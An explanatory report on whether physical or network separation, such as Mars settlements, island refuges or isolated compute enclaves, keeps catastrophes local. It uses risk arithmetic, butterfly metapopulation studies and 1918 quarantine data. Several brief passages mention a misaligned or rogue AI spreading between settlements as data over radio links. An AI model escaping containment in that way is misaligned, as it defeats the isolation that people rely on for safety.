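# Can distance keep a catastrophe local? Space settlement, separate enclaves and selection for prudence

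## What does it mean for distance to make a catastrophe local?

Space settlement is the founding of permanent human communities away from Earth, whether on the Moon, on Mars or in artificial habitats. One of the oldest arguments for it is that people are harder to wipe out if they live in several places that do not depend on one another than if they all live in one. The argument applies to any communities that distance or another barrier keeps apart, whether or not they are in space. It depends on what happens to the others when one community suffers a disaster.

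Suppose a worker at a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses infects himself with an engineered strain that spreads through the air, causes no symptoms for two weeks and then kills nearly everyone who carries it. On a connected planet, he takes the train home, his neighbours fly abroad, and the disease reaches every continent before a doctor identifies it. The countries that had banned this kind of research collapse along with the one that allowed it. Now suppose the laboratory is in one of ten settlements scattered across the solar system, months of flight apart, each growing its own food and making its own spare parts. The worker infects his own settlement and it dies. If a ship left in the two weeks before the alarm, its passengers fall ill long before they arrive, and the port at their destination can turn them away. The other nine settlements survive, including every one that had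 banned the research.

The same accident is a global catastrophe on the connected planet and a local one among the ten settlements. A settlement is a community with its own territory or habitat, on Earth or off it, that makes its own decisions about dangerous technology. A catastrophe is local if it destroys only the settlement where it starts, and global if it destroys or permanently cripples every settlement. Many disasters would fall in between, such as one that killed three settlements out of ten, so it helps to have a number as well as the two labels. The spillover chance, *s*, is the probability that a disaster that begins in one settlement destroys all of them. For the virus, *s* is close to one on the connected planet and close to zero among the ten settlements.

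Distance lowers *s* only for harms that have to travel between settlements. Suppose all ten settlements run their air supply on the same software, and a fault stops that software on a certain date. All ten would fail on the same day, even though nothing had spread from one to another. This is a common shock, an event or shared flaw that strikes every settlement together.

In this report, a settlement is independent if it can survive, and renew its people and equipment indefinitely, without supplies from any other. A compute enclave is the computing equivalent, a group of machines with its own power, software and AI models, and no link to other such groups. Two enclaves could be on the same street, because they are separated by the lack of a connection rather than by distance. A settlement is prudent if it forgoes a dangerous capability, and reckless if it develops the capability and risks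 a disaster. These terms apply to one capability at a time, so a settlement might ban virus research and still build AI systems that its neighbours think far too dangerous. A reckless settlement may also get real benefits from the capability, such as new vaccines.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Someone looking at the nine surviving settlements could draw two conclusions. The survival claim is that someone will outlive any disaster. The selection claim is that the survivors will be the more prudent, so that over time reckless settlements disappear and cautious ones make up a growing share.

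Survival needs to be treated separately from selection for prudence, which requires disasters that fall mainly on the people who took the risk. If an asteroid hits one settlement, the other nine live on, and the survival claim holds. But an asteroid is as likely to hit a settlement that banned virus research as one that allowed it, so the mix of policies among the survivors does not shift in any particular direction.

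The survival claim rests on three premises. The obvious one is containment, which requires most disasters to stay where they begin. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, briefly describes why space might contain them. A spacecraft is a natural quarantine, communication delays limit the spread of dangerous information, and any weapon would have to work across interplanetary distances. The post also lists malevolent AI and alien invasion as joint risks, unlikely to be confined to one world.

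The next premise is that the settlement is self-sufficient. A settlement that depends on imported medicine and machine parts dies out a few years after its supplier does, so the catastrophe counts as global even if it never reached the settlement directly. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2019) uses a definition of a colony that requires it to be independent of Earth and able to replenish its own population. He rejects a large space station between the Earth and the Moon partly because it would arguably always need resources from Earth.

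Writers on the subject say least about resettlement, in which people or machines from a surviving settlement replace a destroyed one. Without it, the other two premises only delay extinction. If every settlement runs some risk of destruction each century and nobody refills the empty places, ten settlements become nine, then eight, and eventually none. Some butterflies live in small colonies on separate meadows. Every colony eventually dies out, but the species persists because strays from one meadow repopulate another. The Practical Ethics post comes close to this point when it remarks that after a disaster on one world, there would be somebody on the other to send relief. But resettlement is in tension with containment, because it needs ships to travel between settlements, and a ship that can carry settlers can also carry an infection.

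### Who has made the survival claim

The image of humanity's eggs in one basket goes back at least to the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. According to an editorial in *The Economist*, which the Practical Ethics post quotes to dispute it, Clarke wrote in the 1950s that humanity had "too many eggs in one rather fragile basket". Clarke is also credited, again at second hand, with the quip that the dinosaurs died out because they had no space programme, though Gottlieb traces the attribution to another novelist, Larry Niven.

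In *Why We Should Go Into Space*, a lecture for NASA's fiftieth anniversary, the physicist Stephen Hawking (2008) said that spreading into space would completely change the future of the human race and perhaps determine "whether we have any future at all". He meant this as a strategy for hundreds or thousands of years. He thought a base on the Moon was possible within 30 years and a landing on Mars within 50. He wanted a long-term base to be on a planet or moon rather than an orbiting station, because people could dig into the ground for protection from cosmic rays and the ground could supply the raw materials a community would need to sustain itself independently of Earth.

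The lecture does not discuss each hazard separately. In later remarks, Hawking put more weight on the hazards that people create. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* reports a conversation in which Hawking called space "life insurance" and said aggression was the human failing he would most like to correct, since it could cause a nuclear war. In June 2017, he said that spreading out "may be the only thing that saves us from ourselves" (Segarra 2017, *Stephen Hawking*).

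Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, has made the claim more often than anyone. In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017), he writes that people can either stay on Earth until an eventual extinction event or settle other planets. He puts the threshold for a self-sustaining city on Mars at a million people. Newshub's *Elon Musk reveals what would make a city on Mars successful* (2020) quotes his test for such a city, which is whether it would survive if the ships from Earth stopped coming for any reason. Firstpost reports a later, stricter version, in which the settlement must also be able to grow by itself.

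The claim has since appeared in a stock-market filing. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes reliance on one planet as "a single point of failure". City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* reproduces the passage, which also mentions the dinosaurs.

Most of these statements focus on self-sufficiency and assume containment. Musk addressed containment in July 2026, in posts collected in Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026), an article on a car-accessories seller's blog. He wrote that dangers from Earth would obviously endanger Mars too, but that the difficulty of the journey reduces the risk. Basenor interprets this to mean that a pandemic or a rogue AI would face the same six-month trip and launch windows 26 months apart as human travellers. That argument is reasonable for a pandemic but much weaker for an AI, which might travel as data,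 and a radio signal covers the distance in minutes.

SpaceX has now shifted its focus from Mars to the Moon, which gives up some of that distance. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) quotes Musk's estimate that a self-growing city could take less than ten years on the Moon, against more than twenty on Mars. But launches to the Moon are possible every ten days and the trip takes two days, so an infected passenger could arrive before showing symptoms.

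*The Economist* raised a different objection, that extinction means killing everyone and neither diseases nor wars do that. If so, a second planet protects against very little. *Practical Ethics* replies that a disaster short of extinction could still destroy civilisation and leave the survivors far more exposed to the next one. The definition of a global catastrophe therefore has to include permanent damage to civilisation as well as extinction.

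### What the selection claim adds

Selection for prudence needs everything that survival needs, and three further things.

Settlements must differ in policy, and the differences must last. If all ten allow the virus research, an accident removes one reckless settlement and leaves nine others. If policies change with every election, the settlement that is destroyed may have been cautious for most of its history.

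Daughter settlements must also inherit the policy of the settlement that founded them. Suppose a prudent neighbour sends people to rebuild on the empty site. If they keep the ban on virus research, there is one more prudent settlement, but if their children drop it, the disaster has not made prudence more common in the long run.

Disasters must also be frequent enough for selection to favour prudent settlements. If five reckless settlements each had a one per cent chance of destroying themselves in a century, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that all five survived it. If the chance were one in two per century, on average fewer than one of the five would remain after three centuries. The Practical Ethics author thinks natural risks to the species are probably not much above one in a million a year and human-made risks are far higher. If that is right, most of the danger depends on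 policy, but disasters might still be too rare to separate prudent settlements from reckless ones.

Selection is also different from learning. If one of ten settlements dies, the other nine may well learn from it and tighten their own rules, but only if they hear about the disaster and correctly understand its cause. Selection would work even if no settlement ever changed its policy.

Nobody seems to have published the selection claim in full, so it has to be assembled from parts. Hawking's remark about being saved from ourselves comes closest, but it most naturally means that some people would escape a disaster that others had caused. He did not say that the survivors would be wiser. In his 2008 lecture he also considered whether intelligent life usually destroys itself once it can build nuclear weapons, which would explain why nobody has heard from other civilisations. Reckless civilisations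 would then disappear, but he did not ask what the remaining ones would be like, and he favoured another explanation for the silence.

The Practical Ethics author, however, expects the people who go to Mars to be "the most risk-taking and driven". If so, the first settlements may start out more reckless than the world they left, and selection may have few prudent settlements to favour.

The philosopher Ian Stoner, whom Gottlieb quotes, objects that a Mars colony would not insure against war or environmental destruction, because people would carry those threats with them. Gottlieb answers that a nuclear war could happen on Mars, but a war on Earth need not spread there. This successfully defends the survival claim, because survival only requires that the two worlds do not fail together. It gives much less support to the selection claim, because if settlers take the same habits everywhere,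 the settlements that outlive a disaster will have been luckier but no more careful than the one that died.

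## How much safer are many separate settlements than one?

Suppose each settlement has a probability *p* of dying in any given century. If there are *N* settlements and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die in the same century is *p^N*. If *p* is 10 per cent, the chance of losing them all is 10 per cent with one settlement, 1 per cent with two, 0.1 per cent with three and one in ten billion with ten.

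Those numbers fall so fast because the calculation leaves out anything that could strike every settlement together. Let *c* be the probability of a common shock in a given century. Everyone can then die in two ways. Either the common shock happens, or it does not (probability 1 − *c*) and all *N* settlements die separately. The total risk is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p^N*

The table gives the result for two civilisations. In one, most of the danger is local, with *p* at 10 per cent and *c* at 1 per cent. In the other, the two values are swapped, so most of the danger is shared.

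| Settlements | Risk of losing all, danger mostly local | Risk of losing all, danger mostly shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 10.01% |
| 3 | 1.10% | 10.00% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 10.00% |

Where the danger is mostly local, the second settlement removes almost nine percentage points of risk and the third removes about one more. The next seven together remove only a tenth of a point, because nearly all the remaining risk is the common shock. Where the danger is mostly shared, even ten settlements remove less than one point. Yet both civilisations faced the same risk when they had one settlement. To tell how much a second settlement would help, people on a single planet therefore need to know both their total risk and how much of it the two settlements would share.

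The same limit applies to a civilisation's expected lifespan. In the mostly local case, a single settlement lasts about 900 years on average. Ten settlements last about 10,000 years if the survivors refill every empty place before the next century starts, and a million would last no longer. The formula also overstates the benefit of adding settlements. It holds *c* fixed, although each new settlement is another place where a disaster that can reach everybody might begin. It also counts a settlement as a full backup from its first day, when it may still need supplies from elsewhere.

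Settlements may also be only partly independent, so that a shock hits some of them together but not all. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) gives a formula for this case. It was written for backup copies of a person or of information, but the arithmetic is the same for settlements. If a fraction *r* of *M* settlements always survive or fail together and the rest are independent, the chance of losing all of them is *p* to the power 1 + (1 − *r*)*M*. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent and nine settlements out of ten have the same machinery, software and crops, so that whatever destroys one destroys all nine. The chance of losing all ten is then 1 per cent, the same as for two independent settlements, whereas it would be one in ten billion if all ten were independent.

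### Why resettlement matters as much as number

If each settlement has an independent 10 per cent risk of dying out per century and none is resettled, a civilisation with one settlement would last 1,000 years on average. With ten settlements it would last about 2,800 years, and with a hundred about 5,000. A hundred times as many settlements make it last only about five times as long because they all face the risk at the same time. If survivors resettled every empty place by the end of each century, ten settlements would last ten billion centuries on average, as long as no common shock occurred.

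The Glanville fritillary, a butterfly, shows how much a scattered population can depend on recolonising empty sites. It lives on about 4,400 dry meadows in the Åland islands of Finland, where biologists have counted its winter nests every year since 1993. An adult moves only about a kilometre on average, so an empty meadow needs occupied neighbours to be recolonised. *Metapopulation dynamics in a changing climate* (Kahilainen, van Nouhuys and colleagues, 2018) uses an earlier division of the meadows into 125 networks, within which the meadows are close enough for butterflies to move between them. Only 33 of the networks pass the theoretical threshold for sustaining themselves. Many of the other 92 were empty for all or most of the study's 23 years.

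A species that lives like this is called a metapopulation, a population made up of smaller ones that die out and get replaced. The simplest mathematical version is a birth-death model. Each settlement founds new ones at an average rate λ and dies at an average rate μ. Let *q* be the chance that one settlement and all its descendants eventually die out. The next thing to happen is either that the settlement dies, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or that it founds another, with probability λ/(λ + μ). After a founding there are two settlements, and both lines have to die out, which has probability *q*². So

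*q* = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)]*q*²

If λ is greater than μ, the solution is *q* = μ/λ. A civilisation that starts with *n* settlements dies out only if all *n* lines do, so its chance of extinction is (μ/λ)^*n*. If settlements found new ones twice as fast as they die, each line has an even chance of dying out, and a civilisation that starts with ten has a 1 in 1,024 chance of extinction. If λ is less than or equal to μ, extinction is certain however many settlements it starts with.

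The margin between the founding rate and the death rate can matter more than the starting number of settlements. If settlements found new ones only 10 per cent faster than they die, a group that starts with ten has a 39 per cent chance of eventually dying out. Starting with 73 would cut that to about 1 in 1,000.

Most of the danger in this model comes early, while there are few settlements. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) describes the same pattern in a related model of a growing population. Disasters wipe out some populations early, but many others become large enough to keep growing more or less forever. Sandberg adds that growth in the number of independent groups has the same effect for disasters that hit one location, but that the analysis may fail if disasters in different locations are correlated.

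Sandberg develops the idea furthest in *Grand Futures*, a manuscript about what civilisations could eventually achieve, which 80,000 Hours called a "hopefully forthcoming" book in an interview with him. *Grand Futures* applies a birth-death model to what he calls a meta-civilisation, a collection of civilisations that can replace one another. Under fairly modest assumptions about how often new civilisations start and how often survivors resettle dead regions, the yearly risk to the whole becomes low enough for it to last far into the age of the stars and beyond, even if each member remains quite fragile. But the model assumes that the risks to the different civilisations are fully independent, the same assumption that made *p^N* so small.

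A shock common to all the settlements greatly raises the risk of extinction. Suppose the civilisation with a 1 in 1,024 chance of dying out also faces a 1 per cent chance per century of a shock that kills everyone. The chance of such a shock in the first thousand years is nearly 10 per cent, about a hundred times the risk of extinction over all time in the birth-death model.

Sandberg and Armstrong find a similar limit by asking how many copies something needs to have a chance of surviving forever, assuming that new copies quickly replace lost ones. No fixed number is enough, because even a tiny chance of losing all of them at once becomes a certainty if it recurs forever. But the number only has to grow with the logarithm of time. If each settlement has a 10 per cent risk of being lost per century, adding one settlement each time the civilisation's age grows fivefold is enough, but adding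 one each time it grows tenfold is slightly too slow.

Sandberg and Armstrong point out that in practice, risks that affect all copies in the same way will probably dominate. If those risks never shrink towards zero, surviving forever is impossible, and beyond some point extra copies don't help. Some shared risks come from the backup system itself, such as an error in the process that detects or replaces a lost copy. The equivalent for settlements might be a single shipyard that builds every rescue ship. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest having several independent replacement systems, which would protect against faults of this kind but not against a shared danger from outside.

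### Settlements that die and refill across a galaxy

Astronomers have studied resettlement in more detail to find out whether the galaxy could contain spacefaring civilisations even though none seems to have settled Earth. In the model in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019), each settled star system sends ships to nearby empty ones and eventually dies. A settlement counts as dead once it stops launching ships for good, whether through extinction, exhausted resources, environmental collapse or loss of interest in settling other stars.

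The share of suitable systems that are settled tends towards a steady level. If *T_s* is the average lifetime of a settlement and *T_l* is the average time it needs to send a ship to another suitable system, the steady share is

*X* = 1 − *T_l*/*T_s*

If settlements last a million years and need 250,000 years to send out a ship, three-quarters of the suitable systems are settled at any time. If they need longer than they last to send one, the equation predicts that all the settlements die out. At the steady level, each settlement replaces itself once on average before it dies. Ecologists use an equation of the same form for butterfly populations spread across meadows.

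To test this, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues ran 117 simulations, each with 10,000 moving star systems and ships that could travel ten light years at 1 per cent of the speed of light. Two of their results are relevant to human settlements.

Distance protects a settlement from its neighbour's disaster, but it also delays resettlement. In the simulations, nobody sends a ship to a system until its previous settlement has died, so long journeys leave places empty for longer than the simple equation suggests. Suppose a settlement could launch a replacement in 1 per cent of its lifetime. The simple equation then gives a settled share of 99 per cent, but a corrected version gives only about half if the journey takes as long as a settlement lives.

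The other result is more encouraging. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years on average but needed about 210,000 years to send out a ship, so the equation predicted an empty galaxy. Clusters of settlements survived because some regions, by chance, had more suitable systems close together than average, and neighbours there kept resettling one another. Groups of about ten could do this indefinitely. A few settlements near each other may therefore be safer than the same number spread evenly, because help arrives sooner.

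The model includes a lifetime for settlements but no disaster that spreads between systems or strikes several at once, so it does not establish that clusters would survive real disasters. Being close lets neighbours rescue each other quickly, but it also makes it easier for them to infect or attack each other.

Complete isolation would not solve the problem either. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually carry some regions so far apart that nothing can pass between them. Disasters could then no longer spread between those regions, but a region that died would stay empty because no rescue ship could reach it. This separation is also about 100 billion years away.

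### What happens when populations fail together

Ecologists call the tendency of separate populations to rise and fall together synchrony. It removes a benefit of having separate populations, which is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose there are two meadows where the number of butterflies doubles in a good year and falls to 40 per cent of its previous level in a bad one, and good and bad years are equally common. In either meadow alone, a good year followed by a bad one leaves 80 butterflies out of every 100, so the population shrinks towards nothing.

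Suppose instead that the butterflies mix evenly between the meadows every year and that the weather on each is independent. In half of all years, one meadow has good weather and the other bad, and the combined population grows by 20 per cent. Over a typical run of years, the population now grows by about 4 per cent a year instead of shrinking. If the two meadows always have the same weather, mixing makes no difference, and the population shrinks as fast as it would on one meadow.

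This holds beyond the example. *Stochastic population growth in spatially heterogeneous environments* explains that populations linked by movement can survive even if each would die out alone, provided that conditions in the different places are only weakly correlated. Other things being equal, a group of populations is also more likely to go extinct if its members rise and fall together more closely, according to *Tail‐dependent spatial synchrony arises from nonlinear driver–response relationships*.

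Independence can also fade unnoticed. Kahilainen and colleagues found that the growth rates of the Åland butterfly networks became more alike between 1993 and 2015, as did the weather in different parts of the islands. Rain from spring to late summer affected how fast the butterflies increased, and rain in May had the strongest effect. Greater movement between meadows could also have made the growth rates more alike, but their measures of movement did not rise, and the share of nests on newly colonised meadows fell slightly. A parasitic wasp that kills the caterpillars was another possible cause, but it did not spread either.

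The link to the weather is likely but not certain. After the researchers removed trends over time and distance, the association was still positive, but its 95 per cent interval included no effect. The butterflies also survived the whole period, so the researchers inferred the greater danger of extinction from theory and did not observe it. Even so, the study shows that separate sites can come to protect one another less while their number stays the same.

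There is also evidence that some synchrony is harmless. *Population synchrony indicates functional connectivity in a threatened sedentary butterfly* found no relationship between how synchronised a site was with others and how well its population was doing. The study had predicted that more synchronised sites would do better, because synchrony can be a sign that butterflies are moving between sites and could recolonise an empty one. But the same movement can spread parasites, and synchronised populations are more likely to disappear at the same time, so the benefit and the harms may cancel out.

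Why populations rise and fall together seems to matter more than how closely they do so. In *Spatio-Temporal Environmental Correlation and Population Variability in Simple Metacommunities*, a modelling study, populations that rose and fell together tended to be more stable when the cause was movement between them and less stable when it was a shared environment. If the same holds for people, two settlements whose fortunes are linked because they trade and help each other may be safer than two that never meet but rely on the same faulty software.

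### Which dangers would planets share?

In *The Precipice*, Ord sorts the risks to humanity by how strongly they are correlated between planets. For uncorrelated risks, such as an asteroid impact, the *p^N* argument works, and a growing number of settlements could give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Ord puts disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values in a middle group, where trouble on one planet makes trouble on the others somewhat more likely. He considers the risks from vacuum decay and from a misaligned AI more capable than people almost completely correlated. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

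For the middle group, separation helps, but less than the simple formula suggests. Suppose war has a 10 per cent chance of destroying each of two planets in a century. If the wars are independent, the chance of losing both planets is 1 per cent. If a war that destroys one planet raises the other's chance of destruction to 50 per cent, the chance of losing both is 5 per cent, half the risk with only one planet. If it raises the other's chance to 95 per cent, as it might for a danger in Ord's last group, the chance of losing both is 9.5 per cent, only slightly lower than the risk with one planet.

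Ord concludes that settling space would help with lasting safety but could not provide it alone. He doubts that it would do much about several of the largest risks of the next century, including misaligned AI and engineered pandemics. He also expects some undiscovered dangers to be correlated between planets, so *c* would stay above zero even for a civilisation that had dealt with every known shared risk.

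He sorted the dangers by judgement, not measurement. The sorting also depends on what the settlements do. Two planets that exchange passengers every week share much more of their disease risk than two that exchange only messages. The correlation for disease therefore depends partly on policy, but restricting travel would not change the correlation for vacuum decay.

A proposal called mitigation through modularity builds on this point. It aims to make disasters less likely to strike everywhere at once, whether or not anyone can make them rarer. It starts with one danger and looks for the cheapest way to stop it from reaching everybody, whereas most arguments for space settlement start with a place, such as Mars, and list the dangers that settlers there might escape. One exercise is to design a city so that if a particular catastrophe struck either the city or the outside world, the other would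 survive.

A city built to survive pandemics and one built to survive nuclear war would need quite different designs, though neither would have to be in space. The first would admit few people and goods, make most of what it needed and perhaps earn its income from software. The second could leave its borders open, but it would need food that did not depend on sunlight, because smoke from burning cities might darken the sky for years. It would also need good enough relations with the nuclear powers that none of them would target it.

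No single city has to survive every catastrophe, either. If the city prepared for pandemics survives a plague and resettles the rest of the world before a nuclear war, the new settlements can include another war-proof city. The plan fails if the second disaster comes before the survivors have recovered from the first, so the speed of resettlement matters here just as it does for butterflies. Many towns could also each prepare cheaply for one catastrophe, accepting that some of their preparations would fail.

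The approach has much less to offer against misaligned AI, because a city that closes its port may still have a radio link.

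## Which disasters could a separate settlement outlive, and when could one exist?

A settlement outlives a disaster elsewhere if the harm doesn't reach it and it can manage without outside help. Dust from an asteroid impact can dim the sun across the Earth but cannot reach Mars. A virus could reach Mars if a carrier travelled there.

### Asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear winter

A large asteroid could kill most of its victims far from the crater. The impact would throw up dust, soot and ash, which would spread through the upper atmosphere and block enough sunlight to ruin harvests. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed research on which parts of the world could best withstand a global catastrophe. They found that no place is clearly safest from an impact, because an asteroid could hit anywhere. An ocean impact might also cause tsunamis, though researchers disagree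 about how large they would be.

An independent settlement on Mars would survive any impact on Earth, but impacts may also be the hazard that people are closest to preventing. The physicist Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, points to DART, a NASA spacecraft that deliberately hit a small asteroid and changed the time it takes to orbit its larger companion by about 33 minutes. Whether the same method could save Earth depends on the asteroid's properties and how early astronomers spot it.

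Ash from the largest volcanic eruptions can bury much of a continent, but the worldwide harm comes mainly from sulphur, which forms a haze that reflects sunlight. Boyd and Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, cite an estimate that eruptions large enough to cause concern happen once every 680 to 2,100 years. Living in the southern hemisphere helps somewhat. According to *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*, ice cores suggest that about 60 per cent of large eruptions happened in the northern hemisphere, and the southern oceans soften changes in temperature.

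Distance from a volcano gives partial protection on Earth and complete protection on another planet. But distance can also cut off help. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia, harvests failed in Europe, and Jehn and colleagues credit imports from Russia with averting famine there. A Mars settlement whose harvest failed might wait two years for a delivery.

A nuclear war could block sunlight in the same way, with smoke from burning cities. Boyd and Wilson asked which island nations could still feed themselves afterwards. They took each nation's food production per person and reduced it by the losses that a climate and crop model predicted for three amounts of soot. In the worst case, an all-out war between NATO and Russia puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and the United States, Russia, China and France each lose at least 97 per cent of their food production.

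Of the 38 island nations in the data, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu still produced at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight. Australia produced 9,483, enough to feed another 85 million people, and New Zealand produced 4,000, enough for about four million more. These figures come from a preprint, and the published paper revised some of them without changing the main conclusions.

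Food is a smaller problem for New Zealand than its reliance on trade for fuel and machine parts. Without these, farmers might be unable to harvest, process or transport what they grew. Boyd and Wilson think the country could return to something like 18th-century farming. They dispute Ord's remark in *The Precipice* that it is hard to see why New Zealand would not keep most of its technology, and they admit that their earlier work may have paid too little attention to trade. One of the best-placed refuges on Earth may therefore not be self-sufficient, even though it has breathable air, fertile soil and several million people.

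The study models a disaster that nobody has observed. Researchers still dispute how much smoke a war would produce, and one estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is 30 million tonnes, a fifth of the worst case. The food totals also assume that farms keep getting fuel and that people share what they grow. Smoke could not reach a settlement on Mars, but Turyshev notes that a war could disrupt the launches and institutions that keep it supplied.

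### Pandemics and the evidence from islands

Historical evidence is much better for pandemics, because islands have often tried to keep them out. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) compared death rates in 11 countries and territories. It counted a quarantine as strict if officials monitored everyone on a ship for at least a day before letting anyone ashore. The table leaves out Tonga because the rate printed for it conflicts with the rest of the paper.

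| Place | Border policy | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict quarantine, 5 days | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict quarantine, 7 days | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict quarantine, 7 days | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict quarantine, 7 days | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | No systematic control | 7.4 |
| Guam | None | 45 |
| Fiji | Partial quarantine | 52 |
| Nauru | None | 160 |
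| Tahiti | Partial quarantine | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

American Samoa and Western Samoa are in the same island chain. American Samoa began its quarantine on 23 November 1918 and kept influenza out until 1920. When the disease arrived, officials recorded no deaths from it among about 8,000 people. Western Samoa lost around a fifth of its population, the highest recorded death rate of any country or territory in that pandemic. At the same rate, American Samoa would have lost more than 1,700 people. Both territories were remote, but distance alone was not enough to protect them. It allowed each government to shut out the disease by closing a port, and only American Samoa's government did so.

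Long voyages made closing a port easier because, according to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures*, infection on board was less likely to be continuing when the ship arrived. Most countries that tried maritime quarantine in 1918 still failed to keep influenza out. *Back to the Future* reports that some governments failed because they acted after the virus had arrived, and others because infected people came ashore before they had symptoms. Fiji and Tahiti routinely released passengers who seemed well, and influenza got in.

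The comparison has several weaknesses. McLeod and colleagues found information on border control for only 11 of the region's 25 jurisdictions, and they could not adjust for differences in immunity, poverty or crowding. New Zealand had no systematic border control and still had a far lower death rate than Fiji or Tahiti, so quarantine cannot explain all the variation. All four places with strict quarantine were eventually infected. Deaths there may have been lower because the virus had weakened by the time it arrived, but McLeod and colleagues found little good evidence for this.

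The islands also continued to receive supplies. Australia's quarantine helped protect some Pacific islands because their supply ships came from Australian ports. The 1918 evidence therefore supports containment and is relevant to a settlement that can inspect every arrival, but it does not show whether a settlement would survive if the ships stopped.

Isolation also leaves people without immunity to diseases they have never encountered, so when one arrives, nearly everyone falls ill at once. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* describes measles epidemics that killed up to a quarter of an island's population, including healthy young adults, partly because so few people were well enough to care for the sick. Later epidemics in Fiji killed a smaller share of those infected. A settlement that kept out every infection for several generations could face the same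 danger when it resumed contact with outsiders.

By 2009, commercial airlines reached every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands. According to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*, this made timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. Travel to Mars would be more like travel in 1918, with slow ships and few ports. The Apollo astronauts reached the Moon in about three days, so an infection would have much less time to become apparent before arrival there.

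Covid-19 showed that closing borders could still give islands some protection. Jehn and colleagues cite a study that found 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 194.3 elsewhere, although islands generally scored worse on health security. Jurisdictions that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while the others had 166.5 excess deaths per 100,000. But the jurisdictions that tried this were often islands with capable governments, so the effect of the policy is hard to separate from the effects of geography and government. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* mentions only a few attempts to measure the effect of border closures themselves, and one of them found no evidence that closures helped.

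In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), Boyd and Wilson proposed choosing refuges before they were needed, and ranked 20 island states as a demonstration. They later wrote in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* that islands' experience during Covid-19 supported the idea, but that even the best candidates had persistent weaknesses. They suggested that preparations by Australia and New Zealand might also help against a nuclear winter.

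Closing a border is expensive for a country that depends on trade. According to *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats*, it can still be worth the cost if the pandemic is severe enough and the closure has some chance of working. Only a more severe pandemic would justify a long closure, or one that stops imports and exports. An independent settlement would lose much less by closing, so it could reasonably close on weaker evidence of danger.

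A natural pandemic is unlikely to kill everyone even on a connected planet. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, estimates that the 1918 pandemic killed 1 to 5 per cent of the world's population and finds no credible account of how a natural disease alone could cause extinction. Such a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. The review treats engineered pathogens as a greater concern because biotechnology could make them more dangerous than any in nature.

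The six-month journey would keep most laboratory accidents from spreading to a settlement, but it would give less protection against a pathogen that could survive in cargo or that caused no symptoms for longer than the journey. Someone who wanted to kill everybody could also send the pathogen to every settlement. Nobody was trying to smuggle the virus past the quarantine officers on the islands in 1918, so their record is little evidence of how well distance would work against an attack.

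### What would a settlement need to survive alone?

Musk's test for a city on Mars is whether it would survive if the ships stopped coming. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, makes the test more precise with two balances. One covers essential materials such as food, oxygen and medicine:

d*S*/d*t* = *P* + *I* − *L* − *C*

*S* is the usable stock of a material, *P* is local production and *I* is imports. *L* is the amount lost for good after recycling, and *C* is the amount that goes into growth or into places where nobody can get it back. The stock must never fall below a minimum, *S_min*. When the ships stop, *I* becomes zero, and if local production does not cover *L* and *C*, the stock lasts for

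(*S* − *S_min*) / (*L* + *C* − *P*)

A thousand people eat about 226 tonnes of dry food a year. Suppose their farms produce 80 per cent of it and they have two years' full rations in store, about 453 tonnes. The shortfall is 45 tonnes a year, so the store lasts ten years. A larger store would last longer, but any shortfall that continues will eventually empty it. The settlement also fails as soon as one essential material runs out, however much it has of the others.

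The balance for equipment is

d*K*/d*t* = *P_K* − δ*K*

where *K* is the amount of working equipment, *P_K* is the amount added each year and δ is the share that wears out beyond repair each year. Because losses grow with the amount of equipment, a constant rate of production can support only a certain amount, *P_K*/δ.

Turyshev calculates this for a settlement of 1,000 people with 30 tonnes of equipment each, 30,000 tonnes in all. About 5 per cent wears out each year, so the settlement needs roughly 1,510 tonnes of new equipment a year, or about 1.5 tonnes per resident, to stay as it is. If the population also grows by 1 per cent a year, it needs about 1.8 tonnes per resident. A settlement that starts with 3,000 tonnes of equipment and adds 1,000 tonnes a year never gets beyond 19,900 tonnes, about two-thirds of what it needs. If it adds 3,000 tonnes a year, it reaches the target in about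 13 years, though this ranges from 11 to 60 years across the equipment lifetimes he considers.

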